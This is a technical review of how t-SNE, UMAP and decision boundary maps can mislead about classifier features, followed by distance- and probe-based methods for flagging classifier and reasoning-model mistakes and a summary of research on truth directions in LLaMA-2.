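A proof in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that agreement across perplexities can't establish how well separated the clusters are. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, which is the average over all samples of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a sample's average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the clusters barely differ.

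By the theorem, for any dataset in which every cluster has more than one sample, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is smaller by any chosen factor but whose t-SNE maps are exactly the same at every perplexity. These maps include every arrangement, good or bad, at which the t-SNE optimization could settle.

The proof uses a cancellation like the one in softmax. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term in the neighbour probabilities by exp(−C/2σ_i²), and this common factor cancels. For example, if samples are 1 apart within clusters and 3 apart between clusters, the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04, but t-SNE produces the same map.

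In the proof, the second dataset can have up to n − 1 dimensions for n samples. MicrobiaNet has 500 features and the validation maps show 5,684 images, so an exact counterpart might not fit into its feature space. The theorem implies that a t-SNE map alone can't establish strong separation, but not that any particular classifier's clusters are weak.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that almost identical datasets can have completely different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of samples, there are two datasets that produce these maps and whose squared distances are arbitrarily close. They illustrated this with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different maps.

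Real clusters can also disappear from a t-SNE map. For a perplexity of 1, Bergam and colleagues constructed one dataset with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of at least 0.42, and proved that adding the same point to both gives them the same maps. A perplexity of 1 is extreme, since all the probability goes to the nearest neighbour, but they also saw the effect at ordinary settings, with 400 samples from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. After they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

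In a high-dimensional feature space, the mean of a class is closer to most of its samples than any other sample is. A centroid added to the data before running t-SNE may therefore become the nearest neighbour of most samples in its class and change the cluster it was meant to label. Placing the marker at the average map position of the class after the layout avoids this, but the marker then no longer represents the centroid in feature space.

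t-SNE can also hide outliers, for a related reason. A sample's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are, so the other samples still pull on an extreme outlier. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest of a finished map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or about 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. On a map of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. An image unlike anything in a classifier's training data could likewise land inside an ordinary class cluster.

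The proofs do not cover UMAP. In preliminary experiments, UMAP, like t-SNE, produced similar maps of strong and weak clusters and was unstable for nearly equidistant points, but its maps changed less than t-SNE's when a single point was added.

### When all the centroids are equally far apart

Class centroids are often nearly the same distance from one another, because neural collapse pushes them towards a symmetric arrangement. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) shows that when more than three points are all exactly the same distance apart, the best possible t-SNE map in the plane puts them all in one place.

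Equal distances give every pair the same p_ij, whatever the widths. The divergence then reaches zero only if every q_ij is also the same, which requires all the points on the map to be equally far apart. At most three distinct points in a plane can be equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so four or more points must all coincide. The same happens with any dataset of n samples if the perplexity is n − 1 or more, because every other sample then counts equally as a neighbour.

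Li and Mossel also proved an approximate version for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant from one another. If every sample has the same fixed width and the number of samples grows with the dimension at a particular rate, then with high probability the best map puts almost all the points in a tiny disc.

If you run t-SNE on only the ten centroids of a collapsed classifier, the best map is close to a single dot. A real program might stop at a local minimum and draw ten separate dots. But 1% changes can reshape the map in this situation, so the arrangement would reflect the starting positions or tiny differences between centroids.

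Samples of one class lie closer to each other than to samples of other classes, and a t-SNE map can show this grouping. Li and Mossel give an example with ten equidistant centres and 100 samples scattered around each. Their settings imply that two samples in the same cluster are typically about 0.9 apart, and two in different clusters about 1.7. t-SNE separated the ten clusters, but PCA did not, because a projection onto a plane keeps only two of the nine directions that distinguish the centres.

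The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the classes of a collapsed network to merge on a map of its samples, but it is a reason to ignore how the clusters are arranged. A flat map can't keep ten clusters equally far apart, so some end up side by side and others at opposite edges. If ships appear next to airplanes, that isn't evidence that the network treats them as similar. Measuring the distances between the centroids in feature space shows directly whether it does.

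The map a program finds can also differ from the best map. Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE may produce useful pictures because it stops at a good local minimum, or because the points do crowd together but still form separate clusters when one zooms in. Their numerical examples mainly support the second explanation.

### How people use the maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive pictures for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Drawing on earlier experiments, they judged both methods suitable for finding a sample's neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between samples or clusters, comparing the density of clusters, or assessing how well classes are separated. Researchers often use these maps to assess class separation when they want to explain a trained classifier.

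Many of the papers used t-SNE or UMAP for the unsuitable tasks, and 44% of all papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The count of misuse depends on these ratings, and a paper that chose an unsuitable method may still have reached a correct conclusion. The rating for outliers is hard to reconcile with the fraud example. The rating relies on a study in which t-SNE and UMAP helped people spot outliers better than other methods did. The rating and the example may concern different kinds of outlier, but it's safer to measure a suspicious sample's distance in feature space than to read it from the map.

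Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use these methods in their research. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated clusters. Four said they did so without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise anything else. A map chosen because its classes look separate isn't evidence that they are separate.

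Jeon and colleagues then asked eight specialists why years of published warnings had not helped. Five pointed to the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods harder to try. The researchers reluctantly suggest that software should choose the method and settings to fit the user's task.

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, analysed the citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common outside computer science too, but that researchers there used simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, which were popular mainly in biology and medicine. The two reviews share an author, and neither was specifically about plots of classifier features.

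### Checks that make a map usable

t-SNE does find real clusters under the right conditions. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that if the clusters in the data are round and far enough apart, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters, although their proof assumes much stronger early exaggeration than programs use. The cancellation that allows weak clusters to look strong can also be helpful. Random noise spread over many features adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores it. Bergam and colleagues found that the map of two noisy clusters looked much the same in 4,000 dimensions as in 250. The maps are therefore a good way to find groups worth examining, including groups that nobody has labelled.

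Drawing the map at several perplexities and from several starting arrangements shows which groups persist. Two scores, each at most 1, measure how well the map preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness falls when samples that are neighbours on the map were not neighbours in feature space, and continuity falls when neighbours in feature space end up apart on the map.

Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of each sample's neighbours, so they can't detect an exaggerated gap. Adding 100 to every squared distance leaves that order unchanged, so the two datasets with silhouette scores of 0.67 and 0.04 would get identical trustworthiness and continuity for their shared map. To detect the exaggeration, one also has to compute the silhouette score of the classes in the original features, where the two datasets clearly differ.

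### Colouring the plane by the classifier's answers

A decision boundary map adds the classifier's predictions, which t-SNE and UMAP leave out. One first projects the samples onto a plane, often with t-SNE or UMAP, then trains a separate neural network to reconstruct the known samples from their positions in the plane. This network learns an inverse projection, which turns every pixel of the plane into an artificial input. Each pixel is coloured by the class that the classifier predicts for its input.

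The finished map fills the plane but covers only part of the data space. The inverse projection turns each position into one input, and neighbouring positions into similar inputs, so these inputs form a curved surface. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that the map shows only where the decision boundaries cross this surface. An image of 28 by 28 grey pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, so nearly all possible images lie off the surface. A real sample can therefore have a different class from the pixel it lands on, and two regions that look separate on the map can be connected elsewhere in the data space.

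Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, measured the mismatch with map accuracy, the share of real samples that land on a pixel with the colour of their predicted class. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, their classifier was 95.3% accurate, but the ordinary map had a map accuracy of 25.3% and broke the classes into many small islands, which a viewer could easily have blamed on the classifier.

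One proposed method projects Shapley values instead of images. A pixel's Shapley value estimates how much it contributes to the classifier's output by comparing outputs with and without that pixel. Two pictures of the same digit in different colours may have different pixels but similar Shapley values, in which case they appear close together on the map.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Accuracy of map from images | Accuracy of map from Shapley values |
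|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement on SVHN is large, but the new maps were less accurate on the other two datasets. On the CIFAR-10 classes, the artificial inputs also looked nothing like the original photographs. Watkin and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem because the map is meant to show how the classifier behaves, not reproduce the data, but a classifier's output for an unrecognisable image is weak evidence of how it classifies real ones.

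In the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, some for bright digits on a dark background and others for dark digits on a bright one. This led Watkin and colleagues to convert the images of these two digits to outlines, which removes the brightness difference, and retrain the network. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. But choosing which images to convert requires their labels. If the test images were also converted, the outlining would have revealed that a digit was a 3 or a 7.

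Wang and colleagues' method lets the user move the surface. For each sample, it stores 16 extra numbers that capture what the projection lost, and the inverse projection uses these numbers along with the position on the map. The user picks a target sample and moves a slider to pull part of the surface towards it. With enough pulls, the surface passes through regions that a fixed one would never reach. Their example application edits pictures of animal faces, such as making a frowning dog smile, and doesn't test a classifier. Each slider setting still gives only one surface, but for a decision boundary map, one could check whether a coloured region remains when the surface moves.

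### Predicting a classifier from an image's neighbours

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether the neighbours on a t-SNE map help people understand a classifier. Their classifier decided whether a picture was about baseball. It computed 4,096 features with a pretrained network and passed them to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers used t-SNE to reduce the features of 9,023 images to two dimensions and found each image's four nearest neighbours on the map.

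The 149 participants, recruited online, each saw 60 images in three blocks of 20. For each image, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what that answer was. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four neighbours in a row below the image. Nobody saw the map itself. The average number of correct predictions out of 20 was:

| Block | Image alone | Group with neighbours |
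|---|---|---|
| First (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third blocks are statistically significant, but the classifier was right on 14 images in every block. A participant who always predicted that the classifier would be right would therefore have scored 14 from the picture alone. Only the group with neighbours in the last block beat this score, by just 0.3 of an image.

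Participants seem to have predicted the class they saw among the neighbours. The neighbours helped most when all or most belonged to the class the classifier would choose, and hurt when few did. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately picked many images whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the benefit could be larger or smaller on ordinary images. They also took the neighbours from the two-dimensional map rather than from the 4,096 features, and the study doesn't compare the two. Some of the unhelpful neighbours may have been close to the image only because of the projection.

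Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. In the first block, this group labelled 98.9% of the images correctly themselves. With neighbours shown, they got 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one image, only 56% of those who saw neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of those who did not. This is a serious drawback if people are meant to catch the classifier's mistakes, because they need to judge the image independently.

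Li, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *ScatterUQ*, designed a tool for this kind of checking that avoids large maps. The user sets one threshold for how unusual a sample may be and another for how confident the classifier must be. The tool then plots one test sample with a few training examples, chosen to suit the kind of doubt:

| Classifier's result | Training examples in the plot |
|---|---|
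| Confident | The nearest class |
| Torn between classes | The two closest classes |
| Sample unlike the training data | The nearest class, for contrast |

Hovering over a point brings up the original image, so the user can compare the test sample with real examples. When Li and colleagues gave a handwritten 6 to a network trained on clothing, the network marked the digit as unlike its training data, and the plot showed the digit beside sandals, the nearest class. They suggest that the thin curves of the digits resemble sandal straps.

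The network behind the tool classifies samples by their distance to an average of training examples from each class, so distances in the plot relate to the decision more directly than they would for an ordinary classifier. To choose a projection, Li and colleagues compared several methods on these small plots. PCA had an average trustworthiness of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for t-SNE and 0.88 for UMAP, and it also had higher continuity than both. The plots had only 12 or 23 points each, so this doesn't show that PCA would do better on thousands of samples. PCA plots of all ten classes at once had a lower trustworthiness of 0.86.

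These scores measure the geometry of the plots. Li and colleagues left user tests to future work, so it is not yet known whether ScatterUQ would help people judge uncertain predictions better, or whether the nearby examples would sway their view of the image, as happened with the baseball participants.

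## Distance to class centroids as a check on a prediction

The baseball participants looked at four neighbours to guess what a classifier would do. A program can instead compute a score from a sample's position relative to the classes and use it to decide whether to accept the prediction. This score is useful only if it helps detect mistakes that the classifier's own confidence doesn't reveal, because the confidence requires no extra computation.

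Confidence here means the highest class probability. Researchers often compare scores for detecting mistakes by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Three distances for one sample

Plain centroid distance is ‖h − μ_c‖, where h is the sample's feature vector and μ_c is the centroid of the predicted class. The Mahalanobis distance, which class maps also use, accounts for how widely a class spreads in each direction. The version commonly used for neural networks has one covariance matrix for all classes.

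The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training sample, after a filter has removed outliers. The filter measures how far each training sample is from its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class and drops a chosen fraction of samples, those with the largest distances. A score well below 1 is a warning, because the sample is much closer to another class than to the predicted one.

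For example, suppose class A has the training samples (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1), and class B has (1, 2), (1, 4), (7, 2) and (7, 4). The centroids are (0, 0) and (4, 3), and each class has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. The classifier assigns the sample (0, 2) to A.

| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain centroid distance | 2.00 | 4.12 |
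| Mahalanobis distance | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Distance to nearest training sample | 3.16 | 1.00 |

The prediction looks sound by plain centroid distance, but B is closer by Mahalanobis distance. The classes spread so widely in the horizontal direction that a gap of 4 adds little to that distance. The trust score of 1.00/3.16 = 0.32 also casts doubt on the prediction.

If A had a fifth training sample at (0, 2.5), perhaps mislabelled, the distance to A would fall to 0.5 and the trust score would rise to 2. The filter can prevent this by dropping the most isolated fifth of the class. That removes the new sample, which is 3.35 from its nearest neighbour in A, while the other four each have a neighbour 2 away.

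A trust score near 1 can mean that a sample is halfway between two classes or that it is extremely far from both. For example, a sample at (0, −100) has a score of 1.03, although nothing in the training data resembles it.

In a fully collapsed network, the nearest centroid always belongs to the class the classifier predicts, so finding it doesn't help check the prediction. The distance to that centroid can still help, because it also changes when the sample moves in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

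### The trust score's mixed record

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five tabular datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. The score identified both correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. When they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, this advantage shrank as the network's accuracy rose. With larger image networks, they found little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they called the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result". They left the outlier filter out of these image tests because it had not helped there.

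They also proved that, under three assumptions, a low enough trust score means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a high enough score means that it agrees. The assumptions are that each class lies mostly near a surface with few dimensions, that there are enough training samples, and that a sample clearly closer to the dense part of one class than to that of another is more likely to belong to the closer class.

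Agreement with the best possible classifier doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, the best choice is 4, which is wrong 40% of the time. The closeness condition also assumes much of what a user would want to check, namely that nearness in the chosen feature space indicates the class.

Later comparisons had no consistent winner. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, measured these AUROCs:

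| Dataset and classifier | Confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 |
| Letters, random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 |
| Credit-card defaults, logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 |

Logistic regression can only draw flat boundaries between letters, so checking the neighbours probably revealed mistakes it could not avoid. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.557. Xiong and colleagues got better results on most of their datasets by training a small network to combine class probabilities with distances to neighbours, which suggests that the two can complement each other.

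### When adding distance made the check worse

Combining them can also backfire. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly and made 708 mistakes. The distance score was

d = √(‖u − c‖² / 512)

Here u is the image's 512 features, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation, and c is the centroid of the predicted class in the same units. Gogulapati computed the centroids and the scaling from 931 correctly classified images that the network had not trained on. Misclassified test images were farther from the centroid of their predicted class on average (0.714) than correctly classified ones (0.558).

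The study compared distance with confidence and with entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. It also tested combined scores, using logistic regressions fitted to predict mistakes on another 1,000 images.

Gogulapati compared the scores by measuring coverage, the share of test images a system could accept automatically. Each score needed a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted images at or below 5%, with 95% confidence. The table gives the coverage with 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images available for choosing that threshold.

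| Score | AUROC | Mistakes in the 5,000 most trusted images | Coverage, 250 images | Coverage, 500 images | Coverage, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None | None | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

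"None" means that no threshold met the requirement, so the system had to reject every image. With 1,000 images, 2.05% of the predictions accepted by entropy were wrong, compared with 2.21% of those accepted by all three signals together. Adding distance reduced coverage without making the accepted predictions more accurate.

The rank correlation between distance and confidence was about 0.39, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. Gogulapati suggests that distance may mostly repeat the information in confidence, with the rest being noise, but did not test this. The correlation is only moderate, so this explanation depends on the part of distance unrelated to confidence being noise.

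Another possible explanation, also untested, is that the logistic regression fits the probability of a mistake, not the ranking. Most images had a confidence close to 1, so even a little noise from the distance could reorder them. The error counts are consistent with this. The combined score did much worse than entropy among the most trusted half of the images, but had nearly caught up when 90% were accepted, with 286 mistakes to entropy's 281. If this is the cause, part of the loss came from how the signals were combined, and giving distance no weight would have avoided it.

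The distance may also have been too simple, because it ignores correlations between features and treats each class as a single cluster. Gogulapati does not extend the result to better distances, such as the full Mahalanobis distance or the trust score. The experiment also used only one training run and unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### A signal that confidence misses

Shin and Kim looked for a distance that does add something to confidence. Since the top probability hardly changes with small moves in most feature directions, two images can get the same confidence even if only one of them resembles the training images of its predicted class. Their detector, Canary, measures this resemblance in four steps:

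1. Run PCA on the features of correctly classified training images and remove the first 512 components. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions, called the residual.
2. Compare the new image's residual with those of the training images in its predicted class, and take the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. This gives two numbers between 0 and 1, s_r for the residual and s_m for the confidence, which are low when the image looks suspicious.
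4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w that best separates mistakes from correct predictions on ordinary validation images.

For example, if two images have s_m = 0.5 and w is 0.8, an image with s_r = 0.5 scores −0.69 and one with s_r = 0.01 scores −1.48. The system would reject the second image first, even though both have the same confidence.

Shin and Kim removed the leading components because they expected these mainly to separate the classes, which confidence already reflects. One test supports the idea that class information adds little to confidence. On ViT-B/16, measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all the training data raised the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 percentage points, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

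They tested Canary on five image networks. For each, they used 77 difficult image collections, made up of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, natural photographs that are hard to classify, and artistic renditions such as drawings. The average AUROCs for three of the networks were:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
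| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Canary matched or beat confidence in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and collection, and never trailed it by more than 0.0002. Shin and Kim's main measure averages the error rate among accepted images over all thresholds and corrects for the network's accuracy. On that measure, Canary matched or beat confidence in 382 combinations.

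These counts make the improvement look larger than it is. Of the 385 combinations, 375 use corrupted versions of the same photographs, and most of the gains are small. The chosen weight on confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95, so Canary could rarely do much worse than confidence alone. One of the larger gains was for the network Swin-B on artistic renditions, where the AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.839.

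It's also unclear how much the residual matters. When Shin and Kim varied the number of components they removed, starting from none, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five networks. On Swin-B, where the gains were larger, it changed by less than 0.001. They explain that the leading components add nothing to the combination where they repeat information already in the confidence score. But comparing the image with its predicted class seems to produce most of the benefit, whether or not those components are removed. The residual can also contain information that affects confidence, since a direction with little variation can still affect the logits.

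Canary cannot detect an error on an image whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class. If a cat image had features just like a dog's, the classifier would label it a dog with high confidence, and the image's residual would be ordinary.

### Centroids of successful and failed reasoning

A language model's final layer predicts the next word and has no classes for "right" and "wrong" answers to a maths problem. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built these classes from past attempts by models that write out their reasoning before answering.

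At every layer, CLUE subtracts the feature vector at the marker that opens the reasoning from the one at the marker that closes it. This is meant to remove the effect of the prompt and leave the change made by the reasoning. Liang and colleagues averaged these changes over 10,000 correct attempts to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centroid. The distance from a new attempt to either centroid is

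d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δh_l − v_l‖

where L is the number of layers, Δh_l is the attempt's change at layer l, and v_l is the centroid's value there. CLUE accepts an attempt if it is closer to the success centroid.

The past attempts were at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, between 1983 and 2023, and at the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Liang and colleagues then had each model attempt the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems 64 times, and compared CLUE's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. The table uses GPT-4o's results when given only the text after the reasoning, because it did better that way. The "constant verdict" column shows the score for always giving whichever verdict is more often right, calculated from each model's average accuracy.

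| Model and test | Constant verdict | GPT-4o | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 58.6% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 59.2% | 85.2% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 73.0% | 77.7% |

CLUE's advantage is large for the weaker model and small for the stronger one, Polaris-4B. It can still somewhat distinguish Polaris-4B's correct attempts from its wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it accepted 89.5% of the correct attempts and rejected 51.3% of the wrong ones.

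On WebInstruct, a collection of questions from fields such as physics, law and finance, CLUE used new centroids and correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's attempts as right or wrong, while GPT-4o classified 54.0% correctly. But the attempts split 1,263 to 2,737 between the two verdicts, so always choosing the more common verdict would have scored 68.4%.

Liang and colleagues also used CLUE to choose among 64 attempts at each problem, by taking a majority vote among the 16 closest to the success centroid. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this raised Nemotron-1.5B's accuracy from 56.7%, with a vote among all 64, to 70.0%, a gain of four problems. Polaris-4B did not improve on that test, and DeepSeek-8B gained one problem, reaching 93.3%. DeepConf, which ranks attempts by the model's own confidence, also reached 93.3% with DeepSeek-8B, but gave no gain with Nemotron-1.5B. On GPQA, a set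 of graduate-level questions, the CLUE vote gained 0, 3.0 and 1.5 points for the three models, although its centroids came only from mathematics.

### Length, difficulty and style

CLUE's two centroids could differ for reasons other than correctness. Correct attempts come more often from easy problems, so the centroids may partly reflect problem difficulty. Difficulty could help CLUE classify attempts at different problems, but it can't explain the gains from ranking, which compares attempts at the same problem. Length and style could explain those gains, because they vary between attempts at the same problem. Liang and colleagues report no controls for length, difficulty or style.

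In one experiment, using Nemotron-1.5B's feature vectors to rank and choose among DeepSeek-7B's attempts raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.0%. This is a gain of only one problem, but if it is real, some of the signal must be in the text itself, not only in the internal features of the model that wrote it.

A predictor can score well using problem difficulty alone. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) predicted the outcomes of 192,315 attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1 with an AUROC of 0.873, using only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem.

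Bulut also examined a finding from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which reported that a linear probe could predict success from the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. That probe easily beat a baseline using length and entropy, which reached 0.59 after eight tokens, but the comparison did not control for difficulty. Bulut built a similar probe on the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem. This result doesn't refute CLUE, which uses the change over the whole reasoning and could therefore capture much more, but it shows why CLUE's verdicts need a comparison with difficulty.

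Some information about correctness remains when difficulty is held fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same logic question, using the first 48 tokens of reasoning that had not yet stated an answer. A probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a language model fine-tuned to judge the same text did about as well, so the feature vectors may not have added much to the text. For CLUE, comparing attempts of similar length at the same problem would help show whether distance to the centroids reflects correctness rather than difficulty or length, and adding a judge trained only on the text would help show whether that distance provides information the text doesn't.

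### Flagging a mistake and explaining it

A high AUROC supports the claim that distance flags mistakes. Explaining a mistake also requires showing that the sample's unusual position, or whatever caused it, led the model to its answer. For example, a distance check could flag a sample that lies far from its class only along an invisible direction, but moving the sample back along that direction would not change the class probabilities. Whatever made the input unusual may still have caused the mistake by also changing features that do affect the answer.

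*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, instead of centroids, for flagging wrong answers and as a step towards explaining them. It studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. A probe on the feature vectors reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models when predicting whether an answer was correct. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

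To find where failed attempts went wrong, researchers restarted the model from many points in each attempt and counted how often it still reached the correct answer. In some attempts, the success rate fell to 10% or less at a particular step and stayed there. No single probe located this step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the attempt's length. An average of five probes was more accurate than the rule, but only under one of two training settings.

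The probe for correctness also missed many of these failures. For the larger model, it gave 81% of them at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the failed attempts that had remained recoverable throughout. When Subhnil and colleagues paired an unrecoverable failure with a recoverable one, the probe scored the unrecoverable one higher 76% of the time. Another probe, trained differently on feature vectors from the same layers, did so only 40% of the time. The way the probe was trained therefore changed which kind of failure usually scored higher.

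## True and false statements in language models: from scatter plot to intervention

Probes can predict that an answer will be wrong without showing what made it wrong. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the representations of true and false statements in LLaMA-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion weights. They saw a direction that separated the two, then went further than prediction by intervening along it to change the models' answers.

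Earlier probes for truth had failed on statements containing the word "not". This suggested that the probes had detected something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself, so Marks and Tegmark chose statements that would reveal this error.

### Simple statements with known answers

They wrote short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, so that statements within a dataset differed in little except their subject and whether they were true. For each false statement about a city, they picked a wrong country at random, with probability proportional to how often that country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise a probe might have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

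Probability is the most obvious substitute for truth, because a language model learns to predict text, and "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. The two can differ when a statement is negated. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the statement false. The table shows how truth correlated with the probability this model gave each statement.

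| Dataset | Example | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China" (true) | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) | −0.89 |

Other datasets contained number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". Some came from earlier research and were more varied and sometimes ambiguous. One dataset contained generated text instead of factual claims, and each text ended with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one.

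### Choosing which feature vectors to plot

A language model computes a feature vector for every token at every layer. To choose among them, Marks and Tegmark gave the model one statement labelled TRUE, one labelled FALSE, and an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They then copied feature vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

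Copying vectors had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. Applying the model's final layer directly to the vectors at the end of the prompt gave words such as "true", so these vectors already encoded the answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the vectors at the end of the statement, over its last word and full stop, encoded whether the whole statement was true.

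The plots use the vector at the full stop, from layer 15 of the 13B model, and leave out the labelled examples. Vectors from the last word were less suitable because they sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China", whether true or false.

### Separating axes that did not align

In the 13B and 70B models, PCA separated true from false statements in each template dataset. The first principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including the more varied ones.

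But some of the separating axes did not align. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so the true statements of one dataset lay on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. City statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in the 13B model's early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction in later layers.

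Marks and Tegmark suggest that the features represent both truth and something like close association, as between Paris and France. Suppose truth is the horizontal coordinate and association the vertical one. True city statements then lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while true negated statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The axes that separate true from false in the two datasets are at right angles. If association varies three times as much as truth, the axes become (1, 3) and (1, −3), which point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. If truth varies three times as much as association, the cosine is 0.8. In each case, combining the two datasets cancels the association and leaves the horizontal axis, which is truth.

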